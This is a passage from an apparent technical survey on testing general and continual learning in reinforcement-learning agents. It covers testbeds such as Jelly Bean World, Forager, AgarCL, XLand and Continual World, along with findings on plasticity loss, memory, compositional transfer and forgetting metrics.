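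Suppose eight new kinds of item appear in the grid every 100,000 steps, each worth +1 or −1. If the values are random, the agent has to try all eight every time. Suppose instead that the items come in two colours, and in each batch one colour is good and the other bad. An agent that has learned this pattern needs to try only one item from a new batch, while an agent that learns every item separately still has to try all eight. If the number of trials per batch falls, the agent is using something it learned from earlier batches.

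If the designer knows that colour matters and builds this into the agent, the agent needs only one trial from the first batch, and the test has measured the designer's knowledge. To prevent this, the relevant feature should also vary in ways the designer can't foresee, for example from colour to scent to the items growing nearby. But the variation must have some limit. Chollet cites the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. A test can therefore measure generality only over a chosen range of tasks, and what counts as related depends on that range.

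A few simple tasks can be combined into many new but related ones. Ten tasks can be arranged in 90 ordered pairs and 720 ordered triples without repeats. An agent that learns each arrangement separately has 820 tasks to learn, including the original ten. One that learns the ten tasks and how to string them together may need little or no practice on the rest. Yet specifying one of the 720 triples takes only about 10 bits, so combination barely raises K(π*). Combined tasks can be a good test of general learning because they reward reuse, a reason the complexity argument leaves out.

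| Change | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|
| Two familiar reward functions alternate on a fixed cycle | Storing both policies and switching between them |
| Rewards are random at every step | Estimating averages |
| An unrelated random table replaces the old one | Quick memorising |
| New items follow a rule that also held for earlier ones | General learning, if the designer didn't build in the rule |
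| Familiar tasks appear in new combinations | General learning, if the agent hasn't practised those combinations |
| An opponent learns during play | Adapting within one game, or more broadly if games and opponents vary |

The abilities in the first three rows are useful, and many agents lack them. An agent that has them could still be highly specialised.

### The case for many fixed tasks

Testing for general learning may not require a changing world. Most human intelligence tests are static and pose one-off problems with fixed answers. As Legg and Hutter point out, a person who is good at learning has probably learned a lot, so a static test should detect this ability indirectly. People who do well on one kind of mental task also tend to do well on others, which is why psychologists can estimate a general factor from a broad set of tests. On this view, an agent that succeeds at hundreds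 of very different fixed tasks has shown its generality, and changing the tasks during the test only makes the score harder to interpret.

Universal intelligence somewhat supports this view. It treats each environment as a separate trial, and the generality comes from the range of environments. If an agent enters 1,000 fixed grids, each with an unknown reward function, it has to learn 1,000 times even though no reward function changes.

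Breadth is also worth measuring for its own sake. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) points out that a system that has stopped learning can still be intelligent, even though its efficiency at acquiring new abilities is zero. Someone who needs a program for a known list of jobs has little reason to care how it acquired its skills.

Chollet argues that we can infer people's learning ability from their skill at chess because nobody is born knowing the game. A person who plays well must have learned to, whereas a program may owe its skill to its developers or to enormous amounts of practice. If developers know the tasks in advance, adding more tasks just gives them more to prepare for. Knowledge can be a poor guide to ability in people too, since a fast learner with little schooling may score badly. Legg and Hutter contrast static tests with dynamic ones, in which the subject gets feedback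 after each problem and must use it on the next.

Chollet objects to tasks that developers know in advance, but a fixed task can still be kept secret. He approves of two competitions, the Animal-AI Olympics and GVGAI, that test agents on tasks or games they have not seen before. A large enough collection of hidden tasks, with time to learn during the test, would measure how quickly an agent learns unfamiliar things at least as well as a changing world does, and would make the cause of a low score clearer. But if the agent starts each task afresh and knows when each one begins, the collection can't show whether it notices an unannounced change, keeps old skills while learning new ones, or learns later tasks faster because of earlier ones. Testing those abilities requires presenting the tasks one after another without resetting what the agent has learned.

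## What happens to agents when rewards and surroundings keep changing?

Jelly Bean World (2020), AgarCL (2025) and Forager (2026) are testbeds that keep an agent in a single world, without resets, while its rewards or surroundings change. Standard algorithms had serious trouble in all three. Some of the trouble comes from changing rewards, some from the lack of resets, and some from the agent's limited view of its world.

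### An endless grid

In its full form, the grid of beans and onions has no edges. Platanios and colleagues divide it into patches of 64 by 64 cells, and the program creates new ones as the agent approaches unexplored ground. The grid also contains bananas, walls, trees and truffles. The probability of an arrangement is proportional to the exponential of a score, which is the sum of one term for each item and one for each pair of items. The pair terms place bananas near beans, walls in lines and trees in forests, so an agent can learn where to look.

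The agent can see up to eight cells away and can also smell. At each step, a cell keeps 0.4 of its scent and receives 0.14 of the scent in each of its four neighbours. This preserves 96 per cent of the scent per step, so after the agent takes a bean, the bean's scent halves in about 17 steps. Smell reaches further than sight but blends all the items into three numbers. In the main test of the two senses, agents with both did worse than agents with sight alone.

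An experimenter writes a task by combining a few reward functions:

| Reward function | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Action[v] | v for every step on which it acts |
| Collect[i, v] | v for each item of type i it collects |
| Avoid[i, v] | −v for each item of type i it collects |
| Explore[v] | v each time it moves further from its starting point |

If v is left out, it equals 1. The sign ∧ joins two functions by adding their rewards. A schedule then sets when each function applies. A fixed schedule never changes, a curriculum goes through a list once and stays with the last entry, and a cyclical schedule starts the list again. Swapping beans and onions every 100,000 steps looks like this:

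Cyclical[(Collect[JellyBean] ∧ Avoid[Onion], 100,000), (Avoid[JellyBean] ∧ Collect[Onion], 100,000)].

The agent doesn't have to do both parts joined by ∧, even though the sign means "and" in logic. If it picks up three beans and one onion in the first stretch, it scores 2. If it picks up equal numbers of each, it scores 0, the same as if it picked up nothing. To make one job depend on another, an experimenter has to build this into the items, for example by letting the agent collect wood only if it already has an axe.

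### Stuck with a fixed reward

Platanios and colleagues trained a neural network with PPO in 20 runs and measured the average reward per step over the latest 100,000 steps. In their first experiment, the usual rewards for beans and onions stayed fixed for 10 million steps. The agents learned well for about a million steps, then did worse, and eventually collected no reward. Agents with other networks and algorithms, including DQN, got stuck too. Some stayed in an area they had stripped of beans, while others turned constantly without leaving their cell.

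Resets would have hidden both failures. Without them, the agent's own success changed its surroundings. A policy that works in a full patch can fail in an empty one, and an agent that receives zero reward at every step gets no signal that it should leave.

The stall is avoidable, though. In *Forager*, Tang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran DQN in Jelly Bean World 30 times, for 10 million steps each, and found no late decline. DQN ended up performing about as well as a search program that walks to the nearest bean and avoids onions. In this version, items appeared evenly across the map with a probability of 0.1, so an agent that saw 11 by 11 cells almost always had something in view. In the 2020 version, beans and bananas grew together in clusters. The network and the tuning also differed, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference prevented the stall.

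### When the rewards swap

Platanios and colleagues then used the cyclical schedule given above. After each swap, the agents in effect learned the new task from scratch, and eventually they could not learn either task. The reported average covers 100,000 steps, the same as the interval between swaps. Halfway to the next swap, half of that average still comes from the previous task, so the curves don't show clearly how quickly an agent recovered.

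In principle, an agent that remembers its last reward can handle this swap without relearning. The network had a type of memory called an LSTM, but its inputs were only what the agent saw and smelled, not its rewards. Beans look and smell the same in both halves of the cycle, so the network had little information about which half it was in.

Curricula affected how fast agents learned more than how well they finally performed. The target task was again to collect beans and avoid onions. Agents that first practised collecting beans learned it faster than agents that started with the full task or first practised avoiding onions. This makes sense because an agent that is only penalised for onions can avoid every penalty by never moving. All the groups eventually performed about equally well.

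All these experiments used a single agent. The simulator can hold several, but in 2020 its reinforcement learning interface supported only one. Platanios and colleagues therefore never used their testbed to test their remark about multi-agent settings.

*Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (Steinparz, Schmied and colleagues, 2022) varied how the swap happens. Its version of Jelly Bean World had equal numbers of green items, worth +1, and red items, worth −1. The two values swapped repeatedly during 2 million steps, either all at once or gradually, and over either 100,000 or a million steps. In a gradual swap over a million steps, a green item is worth +0.2 after 400,000 steps and 0 after 500,000.

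PPO adapted well when the reward values swapped gradually. It did worse when they swapped abruptly every million steps, and worst when they did so every 100,000. DQN failed on all four schedules. Steinparz and colleagues traced DQN's failure to two default settings. Its buffer held a million past steps, so it kept training on outdated rewards, and its rate of random exploration fell to 5 per cent early in the run and stayed there. PPO avoids the first problem because it discards its data after each update. DQN recovered when the researchers shrank its buffer and restarted its exploration at the moment of the swap, but this fix requires knowing when the swap will come.

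They also gave PPO a bonus for surprise, which doesn't require this knowledge. The agent learns to predict its next observation and its next reward, and its policy is trained on

r = α rˢ + β rʳ + (1 − α − β) rᵉ,

where rˢ is the error in the predicted observation, rᵉ is the actual reward, and rʳ is half the squared error in the predicted reward. Suppose the agent predicts +1 for a green item and receives −1. Then rʳ is ½ × 2² = 2. A red item that unexpectedly brings +1 gives the same bonus, so the agent has a reason to try both kinds again until its predictions catch up. The bonus improved PPO's results on abrupt swaps but added little on gradual ones, where PPO already did almost as well as possible. Most of these comparisons rest on five to eight runs. The very small p-values that Steinparz and colleagues report come from many points along the same learning curves, which are not independent,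 so they overstate the certainty.

When the experimenters changed the colours of the items and the background every 500,000 steps, PPO stopped earning reward. It recovered at once when the old colours returned, so it had not forgotten how to collect the original items. With the surprise bonus, PPO learned the new colours too. Rotating the view by 90 degrees caused much less trouble, because the items kept their colours.

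### A slow estimate and a fast one

An agent that overwrites its values after every swap loses what it knew, while one that averages over all tasks is never quite right about the present one. Anand and Precup (2023), in *Prediction and Control in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, split the estimated value of each state into two parts:

V(s) = V_P(s) + V_T(s).

The permanent part V_P changes slowly and keeps what is useful across tasks. The transient part V_T learns quickly and corrects the permanent part for the current task. In the basic version, the agent is told when a task ends. It then moves the permanent part a small step towards the current sum of the two parts and resets the transient part to zero.

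Suppose a state is worth 10 in one task and 4 in another, and the two tasks are equally common. The permanent part settles at 7, so after each change the transient part has to learn a correction of only 3. An ordinary learner that carries its old value over has to correct it by 6, and one that restarts from zero has to learn the full 10 or 4.

Anand and Precup prove that the permanent part converges to the average of the tasks' values, which is the starting estimate with the smallest expected squared error. The proof assumes that the agent stores values in a table, follows a fixed policy and meets tasks drawn independently from a fixed set.

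The average isn't always a useful starting point. If beans and onions swap rewards and the policy stays fixed, every state's value changes sign, so a state worth 5 in one half of the cycle is worth −5 in the other. The permanent part settles at zero, which is no better than starting again. An agent that also improves its policy can still benefit from the average. Standing next to an item is valuable in one half of the cycle and needn't reduce the agent's reward in the other, since the agent can walk around the item, so the average favours places with items.

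Anand and Precup tested the idea in several environments, including Jelly Bean World, and report significant improvements overall. In a sequel, *Permanent and Transient Representations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they argue that the two parts should also describe the world differently. Their example is a city, where the map is lasting knowledge and a road closure is temporary. They use a neural network for the permanent part because neural networks generalise broadly. The transient part is a table that stores recent observations and their values. To find similar entries, the program turns each observation into a set of tokens, such as "tree, two cells left", and computes short codes from the set. The probability that two observations get the same code is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of distinct tokens across both, so it is two thirds if they share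 8 of 12.

The new method was tested on a task with five states, each shown to the agent as a photograph from a particular category. The rewarded action changed without notice every 100,000 steps, over 600,000 steps. The new method adapted quickly in the 30 runs. The older design, with neural networks for both parts, failed to learn a useful policy, and so did the table on its own. The new method also learned faster than the methods it was compared with in Craftax-Classic, a survival game in which agents gather materials and make tools. But the game's rules stay the same and it is divided into episodes, so that result is weaker evidence about adapting to change.

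### Mushrooms in two places

Jelly Bean World stores every patch the agent has visited, so it needs more memory the further the agent explores. In Tang and colleagues' benchmark, a walk of 10 million steps in a straight line took 5.7 hours and used 13.2 gigabytes of memory. The same walk in their testbed, Forager, took about a minute and used 0.1 gigabytes. Forager saves memory by using a finite grid. The grid's opposite edges join, so the agent can walk in any direction forever, and items grow back after the agent collects them.

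The agent collects mushrooms and sees only a small square around itself. In one test, mushrooms worth +30 grew slowly on one side of a gap, while mushrooms worth +1 and −1 grew quickly on the other. With a wide view, DQN gathered the small rewards and crossed the gap whenever the valuable mushrooms had grown back. With a view of seven by seven cells it rarely crossed, and with three by three or five by five it wandered without apparent aim. The rewards were the same in every case, but an agent with a narrow view has to remember a place it can't see and guess when to return.

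The main test adds hidden switches. Purple and orange mushrooms grow in an upper and a lower area, and the rewards alternate between two sets every 250,000 steps:

| Mushroom | First set | Second set | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purple, upper area | +4 | −14 | −5 |
| Orange, upper area | −2 | −8 | −5 |
| Purple, lower area | −8 | −2 | −5 |
| Orange, lower area | −14 | +4 | −5 |

Only one of the four mushrooms is worth eating at any time. After a switch, everything in the area where the agent was eating is harmful, so it has to cross to the other area and reverse its colour preference. As the last column shows, every mushroom gives an average reward of −5, so a policy that ignores the switches does best by eating nothing.

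Tang and colleagues ran each algorithm 30 times for 10 million steps, or 40 stretches, and compared the results with a search program given the position and current reward of every mushroom. DQN earned far less reward than this program and declined slightly over the run. PPO got much worse as the switches accumulated, a sign of loss of plasticity. Continued learning still helped both agents. When the researchers froze them halfway through, their rewards dropped further, because each could then forage effectively only in the area that had been profitable when learning stopped.

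DQN beat PPO in Tang and colleagues' experiments, the reverse of Steinparz and colleagues' result. Steinparz and colleagues' diagnosis of DQN's failure suggests why. Tang and colleagues' DQN kept only the last 1,000 steps in its buffer, so outdated rewards disappeared quickly. It also acted at random 10 per cent of the time throughout the run, so it never stopped exploring. The tasks differ in other ways too, but the ranking of the two algorithms under changing rewards depends on these settings.

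The researchers also tried six remedies from earlier work on continual learning:

| Remedy | Effect on DQN | Effect on PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Pull weights towards their starting values | Higher reward | Prevented the decline |
| Pull weights towards zero | No significant gain | Prevented most of the decline |
| Shrink weights and add noise at intervals | No significant gain | Prevented most of the decline |
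| Reset inactive units | Higher reward | Not tested |
| Use an activation function that keeps units active | Higher reward | Not tested |
| Split values into permanent and transient parts | No significant gain | Not tested |

The averages in the table of rewards may explain the last result. If the permanent part approaches the average of the two tasks, every mushroom will look harmful, and the transient part will have to correct this after each switch.

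### What memory adds

The remedies give the agent no information about which set of rewards applies. Tang and colleagues therefore added a running average of recent rewards to the agent's inputs. At each step the old average keeps nine-tenths of its weight, so a reward counts for about a third as much after ten steps and 1 per cent as much after 44. The average can show that the last few mushrooms were bad, but it retains little after a long walk between areas.

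Both algorithms earned more reward with the simple average. DQN did about as well with it as with the best of the six remedies, while PPO still declined, though more slowly. A recurrent version of PPO, which learns what to remember, did best of all the learners. Its performance came very close to the search program's and showed no decline.

Freezing the recurrent agent's parameters halfway through still reduced its reward significantly, so it had been relying partly on continued updates, even though its memory could in principle have handled two alternating sets of rewards. The frozen agents that used recurrent PPO or the reward average did better than the other frozen agents, which suggests that memory had replaced some of the relearning.

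Steinparz and colleagues had found the opposite in Jelly Bean World, where a recurrent PPO agent learned more slowly than an ordinary one and often settled on avoiding all items. They placed the memory on top of the image-processing layers and trained it on eight-step sequences. Tang and colleagues gave all agents in the switching task their last reward and action as inputs. This may account for much of the difference, because a memory that receives no rewards is of little use when only the rewards change.

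In Forager's hardest task, an agent can't rely on memorising a small set of rewards. Each of four areas has its own species of mushroom, with a random colour and a reward that rises and falls. The reward is a sum of ten pairs of sine and cosine waves, scaled to lie between −1 and 1 and held constant for 1,000 steps at a time. Subtracting the average over the four species then ensures that at least one species always has a reward of zero or more. Every 100 steps, a ten-step signal indicates the best area. Once the agent has eaten 10,000 mushrooms of one species, that species dies out and another replaces it, with a new colour and reward pattern.

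All the PPO agents stopped improving early in the 10 million steps. Adding both kinds of memory helped slightly, but every agent still performed worse than a search program that saw only the same small part of the grid. The program knew the current rewards, so part of the gap is due to the agents having to discover them. None of the agents mastered the task, but Tang and colleagues tested only versions of PPO on it, not DQN or the six remedies.

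### Change that the agent causes

The agent causes the extinctions in Forager, unlike the other changes. An agent that eats one mushroom of the same species every ten steps wipes out that species in 100,000 steps, while an agent that stands still never sees a new species. Khetarpal and colleagues would call the fluctuating rewards a passive change and the extinctions an active one.

*The Cell Must Go On* (Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgarCL, an environment that keeps changing. It is based on the online game Agar.io, in which a player controls a round cell in an arena, eats pellets and smaller cells, and avoids larger ones. The reward at each step is the change in the player's mass. If a larger cell eats the player, the player restarts with a mass of 25, but the rest of the game, including the rival that has just grown, does not reset.

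The game changes as a cell grows. A cell's speed is 100/m^0.439, where m is its mass, so speed falls from about 24 at a mass of 25 to about 5 at a mass of 1,000. A cell also loses 0.2 per cent of its mass every second. Each pellet adds one unit of mass, so a cell of mass 1,000 has to eat two pellets per second to stay the same size, while a cell of mass 25 needs one every 20 seconds. The view also zooms out as the player grows, which makes familiar objects look smaller. The player can regain some speed by splitting its cell in two, which makes each half about 36 per cent faster but also easier prey.

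None of this changes AgarCL's rules. Mass is part of the state, and the eight rivals follow fixed scripts, such as "eat the nearest pellet, but flee from anything larger". AgarCL is therefore stationary when its full state is described, and its rivals don't create the moving-target problem found in rock-paper-scissors.

Scheduled change and change caused by the agent suit different purposes. In Forager's switching task, the rewards change at step 250,000 however well the agent has done, so researchers can compare all the runs after each switch. In AgarCL, an agent that plays well soon grows large enough to move slowly and lose mass quickly, while a weaker one may never grow that large. A low score in AgarCL can therefore mean either that the agent failed to adapt to these changes or that it never grew enough to face them. However, Mohamed and colleagues argue that many real environments evolve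 gradually through interaction, and that benchmarks with abrupt switches leave this out.

The researchers trained DQN, PPO and SAC on the full game for 160 million frames, with ten runs each. SAC (soft actor-critic) is an algorithm that favours varied actions as well as high reward. All three failed to learn an effective policy. Their final scores were 4, 8 and 22, compared with 0.06 for random play. To find out why, the researchers built smaller games without rivals:

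| Pellet-collecting game | DQN | PPO | SAC | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pellets along a path, no loss of mass, with resets | 642 | 605 | 546 | 700 |
| The same path, with loss of mass and resets | 382 | 398 | 285 | 682 |
| The same path, with loss of mass, without resets | 0 | 0 | 2 | 682 |
| Scattered pellets, with loss of mass, without resets | 132 | 4,018 | 0 | 7,215 |

Loss of mass roughly halved the scores on the path, and removing the resets reduced them to almost nothing. An agent that strays from the path loses sight of it, and without a reset it has to find its way back. Scattered pellets were easier for PPO because there was usually one in view. When the researchers cut the number of pellets from 500 to 250, PPO's score fell from 4,018 to 144. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from exploring without resets, as in the first Jelly Bean World experiment, and would remain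 even if the agent's speed and view never changed.

Memory had mixed effects here. Using a recurrent network raised PPO's score on the scattered pellets from 4,018 to 5,329, but lowered it from 5,064 to 4,036 when the agent started with a mass of 1,000 instead of 25.

### Frozen policies

Freezing an agent is informative only if it has learned something first. Mohamed and colleagues therefore made the full game easier by increasing the number of pellets from 500 to 1,024 and making them regrow five times as often. PPO then learned a reasonable policy against the eight rivals. The researchers froze copies of it after 32 million and 48 million steps and let them keep playing. Both copies did well at first, but their performance later collapsed.

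With four rivals, PPO learned to collect pellets and avoid opponents, and the researchers write that freezing did not cause the same decline. However, in an appendix test with four rivals and 500 pellets, the policy frozen at 32 million steps collapsed, while the one frozen at 48 million lasted until the end of the test. The number of rivals alone therefore doesn't determine whether a frozen policy lasts. The researchers suspect that the second policy would also have collapsed eventually, but they acknowledge that an agent may be able to maintain a mediocre policy indefinitely in a simpler game.

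Mohamed and colleagues take the collapse of frozen policies against eight rivals as evidence that AgarCL rewards continued learning. But in the same easier game, PPO that never stopped learning also began to decline before 100 million frames, so the collapse does not show that further learning would have prevented it. Testing that would require comparing frozen and learning copies of the same agent over the same period, as Tang and colleagues did in Forager.

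PPO did not show this decline when combined with any of three methods for countering loss of plasticity. Its final average was 763 without them and between 2,074 and 4,234 with them. Results varied widely across the ten runs of each method, with standard deviations about as large as the averages. There was little sign of learning with the same methods in the standard game, which has 500 pellets and slower regrowth.

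The rivals' scripts and the physics stayed the same, so the frozen copies must have collapsed because the game reached situations that their policies handled badly, perhaps ones in which some rivals had grown large. A policy trained on enough such situations might have survived them without further learning.

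## Do mixtures and combinations of tasks show whether learning transfers?

An agent that recovers after its rewards change may only have relearned a familiar task. To test whether learning one task helps with another, researchers give agents many tasks, either mixed, combined or one after another. What these tests measure depends on whether the agent can identify which task it faces and on what the researchers kept out of training.

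### When many tasks are one problem

Suppose each episode in the grid sets one of three tasks with fixed probabilities: collecting beans, collecting onions or walking far. A label in the observation identifies the task, which makes the label part of the state. Rewards and transitions for each combination of grid state and label never change, so the mixture is a single, possibly large, stationary Markov decision process. It has a fixed best policy, and the agent never has to adapt.

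Shifting the task probabilities makes the process non-stationary, but if the label stays visible and each task lasts a whole episode, the best action in every labelled state remains the same. The shift only changes how much the agent's weaknesses lower its average reward. Suppose an agent earns 90, 60 and 20 per cent of the possible reward on the three tasks. It averages 82 per cent when their probabilities are 80, 15 and 5 per cent, and 31 per cent when they are 10, 10 and 80 per cent.

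Withholding the task label matters more, because a shift in the mixture can then change the best policy too. With fixed task probabilities, the full process is still stationary but only partially observable. Suppose the hidden task is to collect either beans or onions, and the right item gives a reward of 1 while the wrong one gives −1. If beans are the target in 80 per cent of episodes, the first bean gives an average reward of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. If that share falls to 20 per cent, the average becomes −0.6, and the agent should try an onion first.

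### Building tasks from other tasks

Jelly Bean World combines tasks by adding their rewards, while XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world from DeepMind, combines conditions using logic. A goal in XLand is a list of options, each of which is a list of conditions (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021, *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*). The player receives a reward of 1 at every step at which all the conditions of at least one option are true, and 0 otherwise. For example, if a goal's only option requires holding a purple sphere and being near a yellow one, a player who holds the purple sphere far from the yellow one receives 0.

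Neither method can require a particular order. If the task is to touch a red tile and then a blue one, the agent's position on the blue tile doesn't show whether it has already touched the red one. A reward machine solves this by tracking which stage the agent has reached. It consists of a finite set of stages, a labelling function that detects events in the environment, and rules that determine the next stage and the reward after each event. This task needs three stages: nothing done, red touched, and finished. Touching blue has no effect in the first stage and completes the task in the second. If the state includes the machine's stage as well as the agent's position, the reward no longer depends on history.

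Production rules also change what happens to objects. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) use them in *XLand-MiniGrid*, a fast grid world inspired by XLand. In one task, a blue pyramid placed next to a purple square turns both into a red circle, and the goal is to put a red circle next to a green one. If the agent puts the purple square next to a yellow circle instead, the task becomes impossible. The agent sees neither the rules nor the goal, so it has to discover them by experimenting.

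*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tested reward machines on combined tasks. A foundation model, such as GPT-4o, turns a task description into a reward machine, code that detects events, and a short instruction for each stage. The agent receives the current instruction as a list of numbers, and instructions with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Suppose the agent has practised two tasks. In task A, it picks up a blue key and puts it beside a ball. In task B, it picks up a red key and then stands to the right of a blue pyramid. A new task, C, is to pick up the blue key and then stand to the right of the blue pyramid. The machine for C starts with an instruction the agent knows from A and, once the agent has the key, moves on to one the agent knows from B. Creus Castanver and colleagues demonstrated a case of this kind in XLand-MiniGrid, where an agent trained on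 two tasks solved a third without further training.

The foundation model worked out the subgoals and their order, and the machine kept track of them. The agent only had to follow familiar instructions from unfamiliar starting points, such as walking to the pyramid with a blue key instead of a red one. This is still transfer, but less than if the agent had planned the combination itself. The researchers claim only that the method works for new combinations within one domain.

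### From parts to wholes

*Avalon* (Albrecht, Fetterman and colleagues, 2022) tested whether agents could combine skills without being given instructions. It is a survival game in which the agent's reward is always its change in energy, and it gains energy only by eating. The tasks differ in the obstacles between the agent and its food. Sixteen basic tasks have at most one obstacle each, such as a cliff to climb or a predator to avoid. Four compositional tasks require several skills in sequence.

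The researchers trained agents on the basic tasks only and tested them on all 20, scoring random play as 0 and average human play as 1. After 50 million steps, agents using the IMPALA algorithm averaged 0.247 on new worlds from the basic tasks and 0.027 on the compositional ones. Ten times as much training raised the scores only to 0.274 and 0.042.

A combined task tests whether an agent can combine skills only if the agent is good at the separate parts, because weak basic skills would produce much the same result as a failure to combine them. If an agent gets past each obstacle a quarter of the time, it gets past three in a row less than 2 per cent of the time, even if combining them adds no difficulty. Agents that also practised the compositional tasks did no better on them, which suggests that the tasks' novelty wasn't the main problem.

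Avalon showed transfer between basic tasks. Agents trained on only climbing, only descending or only avoiding predators failed to learn that task, but agents trained on many tasks partly learned all three.

He, Li and colleagues (2026) separated individual skills from their combination more cleanly in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained language models to carry out operations on data structures. A single-skill task might be to insert 4 at position 2 of the list [1, 2, 3], counting from 0, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined task might then delete position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. The model has to apply each operation to the list the previous one produced. Training used problems of length 5 to 10, and tests used lengths up to 30.

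Models trained on single operations got better at them but gained little or nothing on chains of mixed insertions and deletions. Models trained on chains improved at chains and did about as well on single operations as models that had practised only those. The gap between the two groups was widest on tasks that split into branches and later merge the results. All the models were almost perfect at single steps, but those trained only on single steps soon fell to nearly zero accuracy as the combined problems grew. A small test with software tools, where one request needed several function calls, showed the same asymmetry.

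Their theory gives two reasons. If ε is a model's error rate on single-skill training tasks, its probability of failing a combined task is at most

C × ε.

C is calculated by dividing the average number of times each situation arises per combined task by its share of the training examples, then taking the largest ratio. If training matches the combined tasks perfectly, C equals the number of steps. With an error rate of 1 per cent, up to 20 per cent of 20-step tasks can then fail, because one mistake can ruin the rest of the task.

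Poor coverage can do much more damage. Suppose every combined task includes a situation that makes up only a thousandth of single-skill training. A model that always fails in that situation has an error rate of 0.1 per cent on single skills but fails every combined task. Transfer from combined tasks to single skills is easier, because each combined task begins with a single step, and a model that gets this step wrong usually fails the whole task.

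Practice at combining skills also mattered in other experiments. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025), a small Llama model that copied worked examples of combined tasks solved 10.46 per cent of problems in the hardest test. One that first learned the separate skills and then practised combining them by reinforcement learning solved 36.93 per cent. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three functions. Adding reinforcement learning to training on worked examples improved accuracy on single functions and on unseen chains of two to eight functions, with an average gain of 40.3 per cent on the unseen chains. The gain was much smaller on chains the models had already practised.

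*Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) offers a likely reason. Models that learn by copying examples tend to reproduce familiar combinations when given a new one, but rewarding only the final answer makes them do this less.

These results seem to conflict with Avalon, where practice on combined tasks made no difference. Avalon's agents may have been too weak at the individual tasks to benefit from practising combinations. They also had less to remember, since an agent that has climbed a cliff can see the next obstacle, whereas a language model that has changed a list must keep track of the new version.

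### Thousands of unseen tasks

In XLand, Stooke and colleagues tested transfer on a much larger scale. Each task combines a landscape, a game that gives every player a goal, and a set of co-players. The researchers trained agents over five generations, with each generation learning partly by imitating the best agent of the previous one. They kept 1,678 pairs of landscape and game out of training and combined them with seven co-players, most of which were also new to the agents, to make 11,746 test tasks. They wrote 42 more by hand, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

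The mixture of tasks changed throughout training. Before using a task, the system played it ten times with the current agent and ten times with a random player. It kept the task only if the agent reliably beat random play but seldom scored highly. When the researchers used a fixed mixture instead, the agent's tenth-percentile score, which it exceeded on 90 per cent of test tasks, fell by about 65 per cent. They used the changing mixture only for training and tested the agent on a fixed set of tasks.

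The final XLand agent earned some reward in 95 per cent of the test tasks, and in all of those that a human could solve. This standard is easy to meet, since one rewarded step out of 900 is enough. A comparison on a selection of the hand-written tasks measures transfer better. An agent trained from scratch for 100 million steps earned about 9 per cent of the maximum reward, while the XLand agent earned 39 per cent with no practice on the task and 77 per cent after 100 million steps of practice.

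XLand's agents always saw their own goal. In 500 simple tasks, the researchers changed the goal partway through an episode, which had never happened in training. The agent then did almost exactly as well as one that started fresh with the new goal. The test shows that the agent could follow a new goal immediately, but not whether it could notice a change it wasn't shown.

XLand-MiniGrid hides this information. Its tasks come from a fixed collection, and the agent gets repeated attempts at each one, so it can learn the rules by trial and error. Nikulin and colleagues trained an agent with a memory that could carry what it learned between attempts. They excluded some types of goal from training but no types of rule. The agent did much worse on the excluded goals, even in the simplest set of tasks, which has no production rules. An agent trained on all the goal types was still well below the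 best possible score on the most varied set after a trillion steps. *XLand-100B* (2024) still classed that set as unsolved.

### One task after another

Training on tasks in sequence is an extreme case of a shifting mixture, in which one task at a time has a probability of 1. In *Continual World* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021), a simulated robot arm trains on ten tasks in sequence, such as hammering, closing a tap and pulling out a peg, for a million steps each, and then goes through all ten again.

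Let pᵢ be the success rate on task i. Forgetting is the drop between the end of training on that task and the end of the run:

Fᵢ = pᵢ(end of task i) − pᵢ(end of run).

Forward transfer measures how much earlier tasks speed up learning of a new one. Let Aᵢ be the agent's average success rate while it trains on task i, and Bᵢ the average for an agent that learns the task from scratch. Then

FTᵢ = (Aᵢ − Bᵢ) / (1 − Bᵢ).

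If an agent starting from scratch averages 50 per cent and the experienced agent averages 70, forward transfer is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the experienced agent averages only 30 per cent, forward transfer is −0.4, so earlier learning made performance worse.

| Method | Final success rate | Forgetting | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning: just keep training | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.20 |
| EWC: resist changes to parameters that mattered before | 0.60 | 0.02 | −0.17 |
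| PackNet: reserve and freeze some parameters for each task | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Perfect Memory: keep training on all past data | 0.12 | 0.07 | −1.34 |

Forgetting and forward transfer are each hard to interpret alone. Perfect Memory forgot little because it had learned little. Fine-tuning had the best forward transfer of these methods, but it forgot nearly everything it learned. EWC kept its old skills but learned new tasks more slowly than an agent starting from scratch.

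Wołczyk and colleagues estimated that an agent could reach a forward transfer of 0.46 by starting each task from the most helpful single earlier one, but no method came close. With fine-tuning, transfer fell from 0.32 in the first round to 0.08 in the second, even though the agent had already trained on every task. The training procedure may explain part of this. At each change of task, it emptied the replay buffer and collected new data with random actions. In separate tests, keeping the buffer or exploring with the current policy improved transfer from a task to itself. A low transfer score can therefore reflect how training restarts as well as what the agent knows.

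The scores also depend on which version of the tasks is used. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) notes that the original version had faults in its reward functions, which a later release fixed.

*MEAL* extends these tests to teams. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) created *MEAL* from Overcooked, a game in which agents cook and deliver soup together, and generated a new kitchen for each task. A score of 1 equals the best possible delivery rate for one agent working alone. For each earlier task, their measure of forgetting takes the relative drop

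d = max(0, (s* − s) / s*),

where s* is the score at the end of training on that task and s is a later score. It averages d over the rest of the run, giving more weight to drops that come soon after training. If a team falls from 1.6 to 0.8, d is 0.5.

MEAL uses the same formula for forward transfer as Continual World, but the formula is designed for scores no higher than 1, and a good team in MEAL can score well above that. If the team that learns from scratch averages more than 1, the formula's denominator is negative, and faster learning counts as negative transfer.

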